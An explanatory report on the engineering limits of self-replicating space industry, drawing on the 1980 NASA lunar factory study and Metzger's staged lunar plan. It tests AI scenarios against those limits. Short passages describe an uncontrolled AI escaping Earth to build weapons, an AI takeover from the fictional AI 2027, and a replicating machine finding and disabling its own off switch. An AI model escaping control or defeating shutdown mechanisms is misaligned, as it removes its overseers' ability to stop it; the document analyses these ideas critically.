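# Self-replicating industry in space: engineering constraints and their role in AI scenarios

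## What self-replicating industry needs and why AI scenarios depend on it

Self-replicating industry is a set of machines that can dig up raw material, turn it into parts and assemble the parts into more machines of the same kind. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-replicating machine in the mid-twentieth century. By the late 1970s engineers were sketching versions for the Moon, where machines could use free local rock instead of material that is expensive to ship from Earth.

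More recently, the idea has become a premise in scenarios about advanced AI. In rough outline, an AI, or someone who controls one, sends a small package of machines into space. The machines copy themselves, the copies do the same, and their owner soon commands more industry than Earth has. The Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* makes a fairly direct version of this argument about a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and catch much of its light. It argues that, with self-replication, the resources needed to start one would be "surprisingly small".

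Few people have checked such claims against the engineering. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) complain that writers on AI have thought carefully about how capable the systems might become but very little about how difficult it is to build particular technologies, such as a Dyson swarm.

### Four activities, and how far each has come

Talk of space industry easily runs together four activities, and progress in one of them tells us little about the others.

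Mining in space means extracting material from the Moon or an asteroid. The spacecraft Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx have collected asteroid samples, and a few companies have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids commercially. Manufacturing in space means turning material into products there, using material that is local or brought from Earth. Computing in space means running chips there, and the chips can be made on Earth, as all of them are today. Self-copying requires much more, because the products must include the factory itself, with its diggers, furnaces, machine tools, power plant and computers.

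Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit illustrates the difference between manufacturing and self-replication. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes how the complex took in ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and produced finished cars. It made nearly every part of a car, but it did not make a copy of itself. *Advanced automation for space missions*, a summary of NASA's 1980 summer study, also makes this distinction, and describes an automated space factory and a self-replicating lunar factory as separate missions.

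As of December 2026, no self-replicating factory exists on Earth or in space. The closest machines rely on parts made elsewhere. Freitas and Merkle mention replicators built from ready-made LEGO parts that have worked in the laboratory. The RepRap, a hobbyist 3D printer, can print its own plastic parts but not its metal rods, motors, sensors or electronics, as Ellery points out in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016).

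In August, Elon Musk told investors that SpaceX planned to build satellite factories on the moon, as Kovac (2026) reported in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. The plan was still a concept, with no public timetable, budget or mission design, according to *馬斯克構想派遣機器人登月建造工廠* (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網. By November, SpaceX was competing for a share of NASA's $10 billion in lunar-base contracts, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*. Even if all of this goes ahead, a satellite factory would not be self-replicating unless it also made more factories.

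### What doubling does

The appeal of self-copying is arithmetic. Call the first set of machines sent from Earth the seed, and call the time a system takes to build as much capacity as it already has its doubling time. Then

M(t) = M0 × 2^(t/T)

where M0 is the mass of the seed, T the doubling time, and M(t) the mass of the whole system after a time t. The table applies this to a seed of 100 tonnes. For the last column, the target is a system of four billion tonnes, which is roughly what Freitas and Zachary (1981) took to be a year's output of all human industry.

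| Doubling time | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Time to reach 4 billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 102,400 t | 105 million t | 107 billion t | 25 years |
| 3 years | 1,000 t | 10,200 t | 102,400 t | 76 years |
| 10 years | 200 t | 400 t | 800 t | 253 years |

The doubling time matters far more than the size of the seed, because a seed ten times heavier saves only a little over three doublings, which is three years in the first row. The doubling time is also the number people know least about, and published guesses vary widely. The world economy now doubles about every twenty years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that automated industry on Earth could double every few years or even months. Freitas and Merkle report that workshops run by the Space Studies Institute between 1978 and 1980 arrived at 90 days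 for partly self-replicating lunar factories with a mass of 15 to 107 tonnes. At 90 days, the formula turns 100 tonnes into more than 160 trillion tonnes in ten years. This indicates that something outside the formula will limit growth, so the result should not be read as a forecast.

The formula also assumes that each machine works alone on its own copy. Machines that pool their labor finish each copy sooner, and the new copy starts to help sooner. Freitas and Zachary give the time to reach N units in this case as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, measured in multiples of the time one machine needs to make one copy. For large N the sum grows like the natural logarithm of N, so growth is still exponential, with a doubling time about 31% shorter than when machines work alone.

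### Closure: why 95% is not nearly 100%

The discussion so far has assumed that the system can make all of itself, a property called closure. Freitas and Merkle divide closure into three requirements. Matter closure means the system can turn the material around it into every part it consists of. Energy closure means it can supply enough power, in the right forms, to do so. Information closure means it can control the whole process without outside instructions. Below, "closure" on its own means the share of a factory's own parts, by mass, that it can make from local material. The parts it cannot make and must receive from Earth are its imports.

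A self-replicating factory needs more than the right recipe for each part. Freitas and Merkle adopt three tests from the 1980 NASA study: whether the factory can make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. The third test links closure to doubling time, because one slow process, such as making bearings, delays every copy of the factory.

Older studies of space manufacturing put attainable closure at 90 to 96%. At 96% closure, each tonne from Earth supports 25 tonnes of factory, but the machines still cannot copy themselves if shipments of the remaining 4% stop.

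Even at 95% closure, imports can limit growth. The 100-tonne seed with a one-year doubling time would need about 5.2 million tonnes of imports over twenty years, half of them in the final year. If Earth can deliver only 1,000 tonnes a year, the system doubles on schedule for eight years. After that its growth is linear, because those imports support at most 20,000 tonnes of new mass a year, however fast its machines work. After twenty years it weighs about 266,000 tonnes instead of 105 million.

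Costs also depend on closure. Ellery's case for self-replication starts from a one-tonne seed delivered to the Moon at $2 million a kilogram, a figure from before the recent fall in launch prices. Spread over a thousand copies, the delivery cost falls to $2,000 per kilogram of machinery, and over a million copies it falls to $2. These figures assume full closure, with nothing more imported from Earth. If 5% of each copy's mass is imported at the same freight rate, the cost stays above $100,000 a kilogram however many copies are made.

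The parts that a nearly self-sufficient factory has to import may be very light. Lists of imports typically begin with microelectronics, which weigh almost nothing next to the machinery that makes them. At 99.99% closure by mass, one tonne of chips would support 10,000 tonnes of factory. For a company with a launch site, that may be as good as full closure. It doesn't help a system with no supplier on Earth, because the factory cannot run without its control chips.

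Full closure is possible in principle. Freitas and Merkle cite an argument by the engineer Friedman that the factories of the United States together produce everything factories are made of, so at least one closed system exists. That system spans a continent and includes people. Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and it still is. Each gap in the production chain calls for another machine, which may itself need parts the system can't make. The list of parts stays finite only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part.

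MacAskill and Moorhouse are far more optimistic about size. Writing about seeds for other star systems, they see no obvious reason why a seed must weigh more than ten grams or so, because DNA stores information very densely and an acorn weighs about a gram. A ten-gram seed would be ten million times lighter than the one in the table. But an acorn grows in air, water and fertile soil, and it produces an oak. It is good evidence that small replicators can exist, but rather weak evidence about replicators that make furnaces and processors out of lunar rock. Molecular manufacturing, in which machines build with single atoms or molecules, would change these estimates. Freitas and Merkle calculate that one proposed manipulator arm, which nobody has built, could assemble its own mass in about four seconds.

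Better AI most directly affects information closure. Freitas and Zachary designed their lunar factory to run itself, but mention control by workers on Earth as an alternative. Ellery warns that human supervision from a distance becomes impractical as the machine population grows. A capable AI on site would remove that difficulty. It might also design simpler factories with fewer kinds of parts, but it would not supply elements that the soil lacks.

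### The constraints

A self-replicating factory first needs materials, and the scarcest necessary element usually determines how much rock or soil it must process for each kilogram of product. If an element makes up 1% of the machines and 0.1% of the soil, and the process recovers half of it, each kilogram of machine takes 20 kilograms of soil. Sometimes it is better to change the design to avoid a scarce element. Ellery considers strong permanent magnets unrealistic on the Moon because the soil holds too little neodymium and samarium, and therefore builds motors around wire coils.

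Energy limits how fast a self-replicating factory can double. If solar panels take two years to return the energy used to make them, a factory powered only by its own panels cannot double in less than about 17 months, even if it spends all its power on new panels. The factory must also get rid of heat. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so large machines need radiators, which the factory must also make. One of Ellery's prototype motors, which worked by heating and cooling a metal wire, turned only about once per second in ordinary air and would be slower on the Moon, where there is no air to cool the wire.

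Particle radiation damages electronics in space, and dust and large swings in temperature wear out moving parts. A system that would double in ten years if nothing failed grows by about 7% a year, so it shrinks if a tenth of its machines wear out each year. Repair can offset some of the loss, but the repair robots wear out too, and they need spare parts from the same production lines that make the next copy.

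Launch limits the size of the seed and the flow of imports, and transport time can slow growth. Cargo reaches the Moon in days, but many asteroids are months or years away, so a fast-growing system can miss several doublings while it waits to replace a broken part it can't make locally. Distance also matters inside the factory. Freitas and Zachary discuss how, when identical units are packed on a flat surface, those surrounded by neighbors have no room to make copies, so the total eventually grows only with the square of time. They answer that good internal transport can keep the units in the middle supplied and useful. That may be true, but the system would also have to build the roads and conveyors.

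### Three scenarios

In the escape scenario, an uncontrolled AI gets a seed off Earth, grows where no one can reach it, and returns with weapons that Earth cannot stop, such as a giant laser or a redirected asteroid. The scenario assumes full closure of matter, energy and information, because the AI would receive no parts from Earth.

In the takeover scenario, the AI takes over Earth before expanding into space. In AI 2027, a detailed fictional chronicle, humanity loses in 2030, and by 2035 satellites made from trillions of tonnes of planetary material circle the Sun. The scenario assumes a robot economy on Earth that doubles in about a year or less. That economy can supply the parts that space industry can't make itself, so partial closure is enough.

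In the resource grab, a country or company with a temporary lead in technology occupies the material and sunlight of the solar system before its rivals do. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that it could then dominate them without any military action. This assumes that imports continue, that rivals don't intervene, and that the doubling time is short compared with the lead. A one-year head start makes an industry twice as large as its rivals' if industry doubles every year, but only about 7% larger if it doubles every ten years.

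## The 1980 NASA design for a self-growing lunar factory

All three scenarios begin with a seed, and in the summer of 1980 a small NASA team tried to specify what one would contain. Their design gives a mass and a power demand for nearly every part, from the digging machines to the roof. The numbers are crude estimates, as the team acknowledged, but they are specific enough to check.

### From von Neumann's constructor to a summer study

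Von Neumann's universal constructor is a machine that can build any machine its stock of parts allows, including another constructor. It answered an old argument that no machine could copy itself, because the machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. *Advanced automation for space missions* retells a version in which the constructor sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows a tape. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together one at a time. Once the new body is complete, the constructor copies its own tape onto a blank one inside the new machine and switches the machine on. Because the constructor copies the tape, the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which avoids the endless regress.

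Von Neumann left this version informal and worked out the mathematics for an abstract one, a checkerboard on which every square holds the same simple automaton with 29 possible states. That work settled the logic of self-replication but not the engineering, because his constructor finds its parts ready-made and a lunar factory has to make them from raw soil.

According to Freitas and Merkle's history, NASA came to the subject through a 1979 workshop. As a sample task, the workshop considered making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon from a starting payload of 100 tonnes, and concluded that an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years and a self-copying one less than 20. NASA followed up with a ten-week summer study at the University of Santa Clara in California, which cost under $1 million and took roughly 10,000 hours of work. The study's leaders had informally decided to avoid full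 self-replication because it was controversial, but in the third week NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, joined the discussions and insisted that someone look at it. Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen then formed a separate team. Three of the four had already published on replicating machines, so they were enthusiasts rather than neutral reviewers. Freitas also edited the final report and co-wrote the later history.

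### What the seed contains

The team sketched two factories. The one that concerns us here is the Lunar Manufacturing Facility, a disk that starts 120 meters across and grows outward. This is the budget for a seed that makes 100 tonnes of its own machinery in a working year:

| Subsystem | Mass (kg) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1,000 | not given |
| Paving robots | 12,000 | up to 10 |
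| Mining robots | 4,400 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15,300–76,400 | 380–11,000 |
| Parts fabrication | 137–20,400 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6,083–7,150 | 56–76 |
| Central computer | 2,200 | 37 |
| Solar canopy | 22,000 | supplies the rest |
| Total | 63,100–145,600 | 470–11,500 |

For planning purposes the team settled on 100,000 kilograms and 1,700 kilowatts.

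Five paving robots prepare the ground. Each carries large mirrors that focus sunlight on the soil and melt it into basalt slabs, a meter square and three centimeters thick. Each robot makes about six slabs a day, and the whole floor takes a working year. Two mining robots, which are modified front loaders, strip-mine the surface and haul roughly 4,000 tonnes of soil a year to the factory. They also tow broken machines and carry the waste back to the pit. They need cameras and image recognition that the team judged to be beyond 1980 technology. Radio beacons reduce this need by letting a robot fix its position to within a centimeter.

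The chemical plant uses most of the factory's power. Magnets first pull out the small amount of free iron in the soil, and heating drives off trapped gases such as hydrogen and nitrogen. Hydrofluoric acid then dissolves the minerals. Silicon leaves as a gas, silicon tetrafluoride, while iron, aluminum, magnesium, calcium and titanium stay behind as fluoride salts. Further steps separate the salts, sodium strips the fluorine from them to leave metal, and the plant recovers the acid and the sodium for the next batch. The 1980 team scaled the plant from earlier design studies. Its estimate of the plant's power use spans a wide range because it paired the lightest plant with the lowest power per kilogram, and the heaviest with the highest. Researchers have since tested other ways to extract metal from regolith.

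The fabrication sector turns the output into parts with only four main processes. A casting robot makes plaster molds, mostly for aluminum parts. A vapor process deposits thin aluminum sheet for solar cells, mirrors and wire. An extruder spins basalt into insulating thread, and a carbon dioxide laser cuts, welds and finishes. A separate plant makes electronics. Assembly robots fit the parts together, and mobile robots carry the finished products to the rim of the disk, where they install new machinery or repair the old.

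A central computer, partly buried to shield it from radiation, controls the whole factory. The team estimated that a full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. That was a large amount of data in 1980, but a phone can now store it.

A canopy of solar cells, three or four meters up, covers the disk's entire area of about 11,300 square meters. If the cells convert 15% of the sunlight, the figure the team used for its other factory, the canopy yields about 2,400 kilowatts with the Sun overhead. That is enough for the planned 1,700 kilowatts but far short of the 11,500 at the top of the range, so the design depends on a chemical plant that uses relatively little power. The team expected this because the process works with liquids at low temperature.

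The team chose the 100-tonne total before drawing up the mass budget. It was roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions, it lay between earlier estimates, and Frosch had used it in public. The one-year replication time was also a starting assumption. The budget therefore tests only whether about 100 tonnes of machines could make another 100 tonnes in a year. This is a real test, since the entries could have added up to a thousand tonnes, and 100 tonnes does lie between their low and high sums. But some of the entries are very uncertain. The low figure for parts fabrication, 137 kilograms, cannot include the electronics plant, which the same budget lists at 3,000 kilograms. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, lists the plant at 7,000 kilograms. The 1981 paper by Freitas and Zachary presents the same design with the same basic figures, so it does not independently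 check them.

### Does the soil hold enough of everything?

To estimate materials closure, the team asked how much soil the factory must process for each kilogram of machinery. For any one element n, this extraction ratio is

R_n = O_n / (E_n × I_n)

where O_n is the element's share of the finished machinery, I_n its share of the soil, and E_n the fraction that the plant recovers, which the team set at 93% for every element. The highest ratio sets the total, because one batch of soil can yield all the elements in turn. If the factory processes only R kilograms of soil per kilogram of output, closure is the sum, over all elements, of O_n or O_n × R/R_n, whichever is smaller.

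The amount of soil needed depends heavily on which elements the machines contain. With the mix of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, full closure takes 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. A list of 28 elements, drawn from average American consumption, takes 1,631 kilograms, and the lunar factory's own list of 18 takes 45. All three mixes pass 90% closure at between 2 and 14 kilograms, so most of the soil is needed for the last tenth of the machinery's mass.

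A designer can therefore either import the last few percent or do without the rare elements, and the team's baseline design did without them. The team listed the metals, building materials and electronic materials that the factory needed, then the chemicals required to produce them, then the chemicals required to produce those, and so on until the list stopped growing. The final list required 18 elements: iron, aluminum, magnesium, titanium, manganese, chromium, carbon, silicon, calcium, oxygen, phosphorus, boron, fluorine, nitrogen, hydrogen, sodium, chlorine and sulfur. Copper is not among them, so the wires are aluminum with basalt insulation.

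This shows that each material on the list can come from others on the list or from the soil. It is harder to show that there is enough of each. At a ratio of 40, the team's working value, a year's soil holds far more iron, aluminum and silicon than a 100-tonne factory can use, but only about 200 kilograms of hydrogen. The machines themselves contain hardly any hydrogen, but every copy of the factory needs its own stock of water, ammonia and acids. The team budgeted 190 kilograms of hydrogen for these, leaving 10 for losses.

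That is very tight, because the 200 kilograms assumes perfect recovery. At the 93% recovery the team assumed elsewhere, the plant would get only 186 kilograms, less than it needs. The team's more exact figure for hydrogen in soil from the lunar plains, nearly 55 parts per million instead of 50, would make up the difference, but a bad leak would still leave too little for the next copy. The team suggested several remedies, including richer soil, slower replication and hydrogen from Earth. The plant needs much less boron, at most four kilograms for its electronics, but the team could only guess which lunar minerals contain it, so they could not specify how to extract it.

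### A million parts and no parts list

A factory with all the right metals must still be able to make its own components. W. E. Bradley, who contributed a note to the study, recalled a member of NASA's advisory council asking why nobody simply programmed a lathe to produce another lathe. Bradley replied that a lathe also needs a motor, a tool grinder and cutting tools, and cannot make any of these without other machines.

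*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* describes what a rigorous proof of parts closure would require. Engineers would have to list every type and size of part in the seed, down to the screws and washers, with the number of each, and then show that the factory could make them all in those numbers within the year. The appendix estimates that this would take tens of thousands of hours of work, more than the entire ten-week summer study had. A dozen engineers could have done it in one to a few years, but the team did not have time to attempt it.

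The NASA team started from a general list of the parts found in machines on Earth, such as bolts, pulleys, shafts, springs and pipes. They reasoned that if the four processes could make every class of part on the list, they could probably make the factory. The team then assumed a "typical part" of 100 grams, which is lighter than the average part in a car or an aircraft. A 100-tonne seed would contain a million of these, in perhaps a thousand different kinds. To make them all in a year, the casting robot would have to mold one about every 30 seconds without stopping. The team thought this feasible because most parts would be simple or would already have a pattern in the robot's library.

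This makes parts closure plausible for brackets and housings, which account for much of a machine's mass, but it is weak evidence for other parts. The general list includes gaskets, seals and hoses, which on Earth are usually rubber or plastic, and none of the four processes obviously makes either material. The list includes no motors, lenses or chips. An average part is also a poor guide to closure, because a factory that can make 999 of the 1,000 kinds of part it needs still stops if the missing one is an essential valve. Even for the laser, which is needed to finish other parts, the question of parts and assembly closure "cannot be answered satisfactorily at the present time", according to the appendix. One proposal there is that a laser could shape the mirrors for the next laser.

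The team used the term "vitamin parts" for items that might have to come from Earth, and named microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. Bradley thought it practically inevitable that chips and computer memory would come from outside. The study's baseline factory makes everything, including its own electronics, but the team concluded in its closure analysis that it may be cheaper to make only 90 to 95% of each 100-tonne copy and ship the other 5 to 10 tonnes.

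### The growth schedule

The seed spends its first working year unpacking. After that the team assumed that it makes its own mass every working year. These are some of the outputs it calculated, in tonnes a year:

| Calendar years | Working years | Each unit builds its own copy | All units pool their labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 20 | 10 | 51,200 | 1.2 million |
| 30 | 15 | 1.6 million | 184 million |
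| 36 | 18 | 13 million | 3.7 billion |

The study claims that the factory could match the yearly output of all human industry, about four billion tonnes, after 18 years, and Freitas and Zachary repeat the claim. These are working years, and the study's growth table counts two calendar years for each, presumably because solar-powered machines stand idle through the two-week lunar night. The factory would therefore take 36 calendar years to reach that output, and "one-year" replication would take two.

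The claim also depends on the last column, in which every machine on the Moon helps to build the next unit and no time is lost to transport or coordination. If each unit builds alone, output after the same 36 years is about 280 times smaller. Neither column allows for wear. If a tenth of the machinery wore out every working year, the output of units building alone would be less than half the figure shown, though this reduction is far smaller than the one caused by building alone.

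The team also considered how to stop such a factory. It proposed a built-in limit on the number of generations and a radio signal from Earth that cuts the main power supply. It then asked how simple a machine could be and still find and disable its own off switch. It tentatively concluded that the machine would need to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and rebuild its own hardware. A factory that repairs itself without human help already needs some of these abilities. The team considered it nearly impossible to guarantee the good behavior of an intelligent replicating system, and urged that research on keeping such machines beneficial be done before they came into wide use.

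### What the team asked for, and what happened

The team wanted NASA to start at once with a demonstration on Earth. A robot arm with a computer would assemble a second robot from ready-made subassemblies, copy its software onto a diskette, insert the diskette and press the start button. The second robot would then have to build a third, to prove that it could also replicate. In later phases the robots would receive only metal bars and sheets, and finally only ore and soil. The team estimated that the first demonstration would take about five years and cost $5 million to $50 million in 1980 dollars. It expected the last phase to be the hardest by far, since the machines would then have to make everything they are built from.

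The study's timeline ran for 20 years from first concepts to operational readiness. In its conclusions, the team called for a factory at work on the Moon "early in the next century", more research on lunar materials, and studies of the political and military consequences. The team was optimistic partly because the manufacturer Fujitsu FANUC was about to open a plant in Japan where robots would build robots under about 100 supervisors. That plant could not yet make all of its own machines and components, but the team judged that the automation for lunar fabrication and assembly could be ready in 10 to 20 years, given enough money.

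Freitas and Merkle recount that Frosch left NASA when the administration changed in 1981, and the agency's new leaders chose not to fund the plan. Von Tiesenhausen submitted a proposal for further work on closure, apparently without result. Charles Rosen, a roboticist who had praised the design, tried and failed to interest the National Science Foundation. Since nobody paid for even the first demonstration, the missed date is weak evidence about whether the design would have worked. In June 1983 Frosch wrote to Freitas that he still considered the subject important but knew of no one seriously working on it.

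## Starting small: Metzger's plan to build up lunar industry in stages

Some thirty years after Frosch's letter, four researchers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center returned to the subject in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016). They wanted to avoid the most expensive requirement of the 1980 design, that all 100 tonnes arrive before the factory can copy anything. They proposed landing a few tonnes of machines that cannot copy themselves and having each generation build a more capable one.

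The plan starts with modern machines sent from Earth. They can make only poor alloys and simple parts from lunar soil, so the machines they build are heavier and cruder than the originals. Metzger and colleagues compare this second generation to the equipment of the 1700s. They expect lunar industry to reach present-day technology within a few decades, because engineers on Earth have already invented most of what it needs and can ship parts that are hard to make on the Moon in the meantime.

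Metzger and his colleagues avoid calling this industry a "self-replicator" because no generation makes an exact copy of itself and the machines don't have to stay together as a set. For example, one laboratory could make the chips for every site on the Moon.

### Seven generations

The first set of machines weighs about 7.7 tonnes. It consists of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a two-tonne power station. The excavators together weigh less than half a tonne, compared with 4.4 tonnes for the mining robots in the 1980 seed. The set uses 64 kilowatts, including 40 for the printers, and makes about four kilograms of parts an hour.

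| Generation | Materials and products added | Source of electronics | Mass relative to Earth-built machines | Control of the robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Built into machines from Earth | 1 | People, from Earth or a lunar base |
| 2.0 | None | Finished boxes from Earth | 2.5 | People on Earth |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber, some chemicals | Boxes from Earth, a few crude local components | 2.5 | People on Earth |
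| 3.0 | More chemicals, simple fabrics | 90% local, chips from Earth | 1.5 | People, with trials of autonomy |
| 4.0 | Layered materials, chip-making machines | 95% local | 1 | Autonomous, closely supervised |
| 5.0 | Chips, complete robots | 99% local | 1 | Autonomous, loosely supervised |
| 6.0 | Everything else the industry needs | 100% local | 1 | Almost fully autonomous |

As a rough allowance for breakdowns, the model retires nearly all machines when the next generation is ready and keeps only the solar cells and robots. The exception is generations 2.0 and 2.5, which work side by side. Generation 3.0 also has to make 80 tonnes of construction equipment, because chip making needs dust-free buildings.

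Metzger and colleagues put all this into a spreadsheet that balances mass, energy and production time. In the fast case the machines work at full capacity. In the slow case they average half of that, which leaves time for experiments and for the robots to catch up on assembly. The total mass then stays around 100 tonnes until the industry can make everything itself.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
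| Landed from Earth | 12 t | 41 t |
| Machinery at the end | 156 t | 40,000 t |
| Humanoid robots at the end | 60 | 100,000 |
| Cost of launch to low Earth orbit | about $0.5 billion | about $1.6 billion |

The last row uses the paper's launch price of $10,000 a kilogram and its estimate that landing each kilogram on the Moon requires launching four to low Earth orbit. It excludes the cost of the landers, machine development and the wages of operators on Earth. Seven generations at two years each would take 14 years, but the paper's schedule is about 20. In the fast case, the first 7.7 tonnes double a little over twelve times, or roughly once a year.

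Generation 5.0 also sets aside material for six spacecraft, which carry 72 tonnes of machines and robots to the asteroid belt. The industry has to move because the ice at the lunar poles, its source of carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen, is limited. From then on, Metzger and colleagues assume it triples every year, doubling about every seven and a half months. At that rate it would use more energy than the United States within 11 years, and a million times more after another 12. They add that the first nation to control such an industry would have a permanent lead over any other.

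### What the result depends on

Printer speed matters most to the plan. The two main cases assume that each printer makes half a kilogram an hour, while commercial machines of the time made 0.10 to 0.15. At the assumed speed, and with sunlight 70% of the time, eight printers make about 25 tonnes a year, so they need about nine months to make a crude second-generation set of 18 tonnes. At 0.1 kilograms an hour, they need almost four years. Metzger and colleagues found that with printers this slow, a generation could last up to ten years, during which machines would fail and operators' wages would add up. They suggest printing molds and casting most parts in aluminum or iron, which they think should easily reach one kilogram an hour. That may well be right, but faster manufacturing would also need a larger refinery and plastics plant, because those in the first set together supply only just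 over four kilograms an hour.

A few high points near the lunar poles get enough sunlight for solar panels to run the industry about 70% of the time. Closer to the equator, the panels could run it only 40% of the time, which alone reduces the final industry to less than a tenth of the size. A good site therefore increases the industry's final size more than a much heavier seed does.

The model's robots assemble an average machine in four working weeks in the early generations and eight in the last. If they take three times as long, the mass landed from Earth rises from 41 to about 83 tonnes, because more robots have to come from Earth early on. If they are three times faster, it falls to about 12 tonnes. An operator with slow robots could still keep the launch mass down by adding six to eight years to the schedule.

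People on Earth steer the first robots through a virtual copy of the site, which hides the signal delay of about 2.5 seconds. Later robots learn from their own successes and failures, at a level the roboticist Hans Moravec called "mouse-like" and expected by 2030. The plan therefore needs only AI far below human level until the industry leaves the Moon. Better AI would save on wages and perhaps assembly time, but it would help much less with slow printers or darkness.

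Metzger and colleagues vary these assumptions one at a time and conclude that the plan is feasible over a wide range. This doesn't show that the plan would work if several assumptions failed together, and a real project could easily have slow printers, a poor site and clumsy robots all at once. The team had field-tested excavators and basic oxygen plants on Earth, but the machines were otherwise largely untested, and nobody had run the whole chain from soil to finished machine. The figure of 2.5 for the extra weight of crude machines is a guess, and the team calls its assessment "very rough".

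### What incomplete closure costs

The plan goes to great lengths to reach 100% closure, and the reason is arithmetic. A seed of mass M0 that doubles n times adds M0 × (2^n − 1) of new machinery. If the industry can make a share c of that machinery itself, then

imports = (1 − c) × M0 × (2^n − 1)

Ten doublings of a 100-tonne seed add 102,300 tonnes. The flight counts in the table are the imported mass divided by 15 tonnes, the approximate payload Creech gives in *NASA’S Human Landing System* for the cargo landers SpaceX and Blue Origin are developing for NASA.

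| Closure | Imports over ten doublings | Cargo landings |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20,460 t | 1,364 |
| 90% | 10,230 t | 682 |
| 95% | 5,115 t | 341 |
| 99% | 1,023 t | 69 |
| 99.9% | 102 t | 7 |

Higher closure only delays the problem, because each halving of the imported share allows just one more doubling. Going from 80% to 99.9% closure cuts the imported share 200-fold, which allows between seven and eight more doublings. Replacing worn-out machines also requires imports, which the table leaves out.

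Electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the first 7.7-tonne set, or 5%, so an industry that made everything except electronics would reach about 95% closure. In Generation 4.0, lunar industry makes 95% of its electronics and imports the rest, mainly chips, so imports fall to roughly 0.25% of total mass. At that share, doubling a 100-tonne seed ten times would take 256 tonnes from Earth, or 18 landings. The next ten doublings would take about 262,000 tonnes, or more than 17,000 landings.

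This is why Metzger and colleagues conclude that the Moon must eventually make its own chips, however light they are. They expect the chips alone to become too expensive to launch within a few decades. Earth's chip factories would be a second limit, since their output for the Moon would have to double as often as the lunar industry does. But by the same arithmetic, chip imports are affordable at first. An owner who can count on regular deliveries could put off making chips until the industry weighs tens of thousands of tonnes.

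### Adding industry to a lunar outpost

In a follow-up paper, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, Metzger (2016) estimated the cost of the hardware as well as the launch. The International Space Station cost about $150 billion and weighs about 420 tonnes, which works out to roughly $360 million a tonne. Metzger applied that rate to the 48 to 168 tonnes needed in low Earth orbit and got $17 billion to $60 billion, spread over three decades. Metzger considers this too high, because factory machines need not meet the safety standards of a crewed station and many would be identical. The estimate could also be too low, since nobody has designed the machines and a price per tonne is a poor guide to the cost of making a new technology work.

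The first paper called a human presence desirable but not mandatory. In the follow-up, Metzger wanted people on site, conceding that without them the original model "may prove far too simplistic" because the robots of 2016 could not diagnose and repair one another. A broken excavator could stop the whole site until a replacement arrived, and the replacement might fail for the same undiagnosed reason. Metzger proposed building the industry at a lunar outpost, where astronauts would repair the machines that supplied them with oxygen, water and spare parts. He took the cost of such an outpost, $88 billion, from an earlier study by Spudis and Lavoie. Outpost and industry together would use up to a third of the civil space budgets of the countries that run the space station. Elsewhere in the paper the figure is $9 billion a year for 40 years, or $360 billion in total. The 12 tonnes of the slow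 case are a poor guide to the cost of the whole project.

The follow-up also misstates some earlier results. It states that 42 landed tonnes produce up to 100,000 tonnes of machinery, a ratio it gives as more than 20,000 to 1. The original model gave 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots, or about 1,000 to 1. Metzger puts the closure of the 1980 factory at 80%, although its designers considered importing 10% at most.

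It is unclear who would buy the output. Metzger's first product is water from lunar ice or asteroids, which a depot in space would split into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. Space agencies would buy the fuel for their missions, and so would operators of space tugs, which could lift communications satellites to their final orbits faster than the satellites' own electric thrusters can. Metzger estimates that the months lost to a slow ascent can cost a satellite's owner $100 million or more. This market is small, and it would pay for mining and fuel production but not for chip plants or robot factories. Metzger accepts that the full system may take decades to earn back its cost. Private investors won't wait that long, so governments would have to lead.

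Ellery is more hopeful about investors. Investors discount future income. At 10% a year, a dollar earned in 30 years is worth less than six cents today. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting*, Ellery points out that an ordinary factory has a fixed capacity, so discounting steadily erodes the value of its income, while a self-replicating factory can grow faster than the discount rate. If each machine makes two more every six months, one machine becomes about a million in six years. The six-month interval is an assumption, however, and a million machines earn a million times as much as one only if buyers want all their products at the original price. Ellery admits that attracting capital will be challenging.

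Metzger also explains why to build such an industry on the Moon when it would be easier and cheaper on Earth. Metzger argues that Earth's industry could not grow even tenfold without great harm to living things, whereas machines can work where nothing lives. That is a good reason for a society that wants to protect its planet, but it gives an owner who only wants to grow quickly no reason to start on the Moon.

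### What companies and governments are planning

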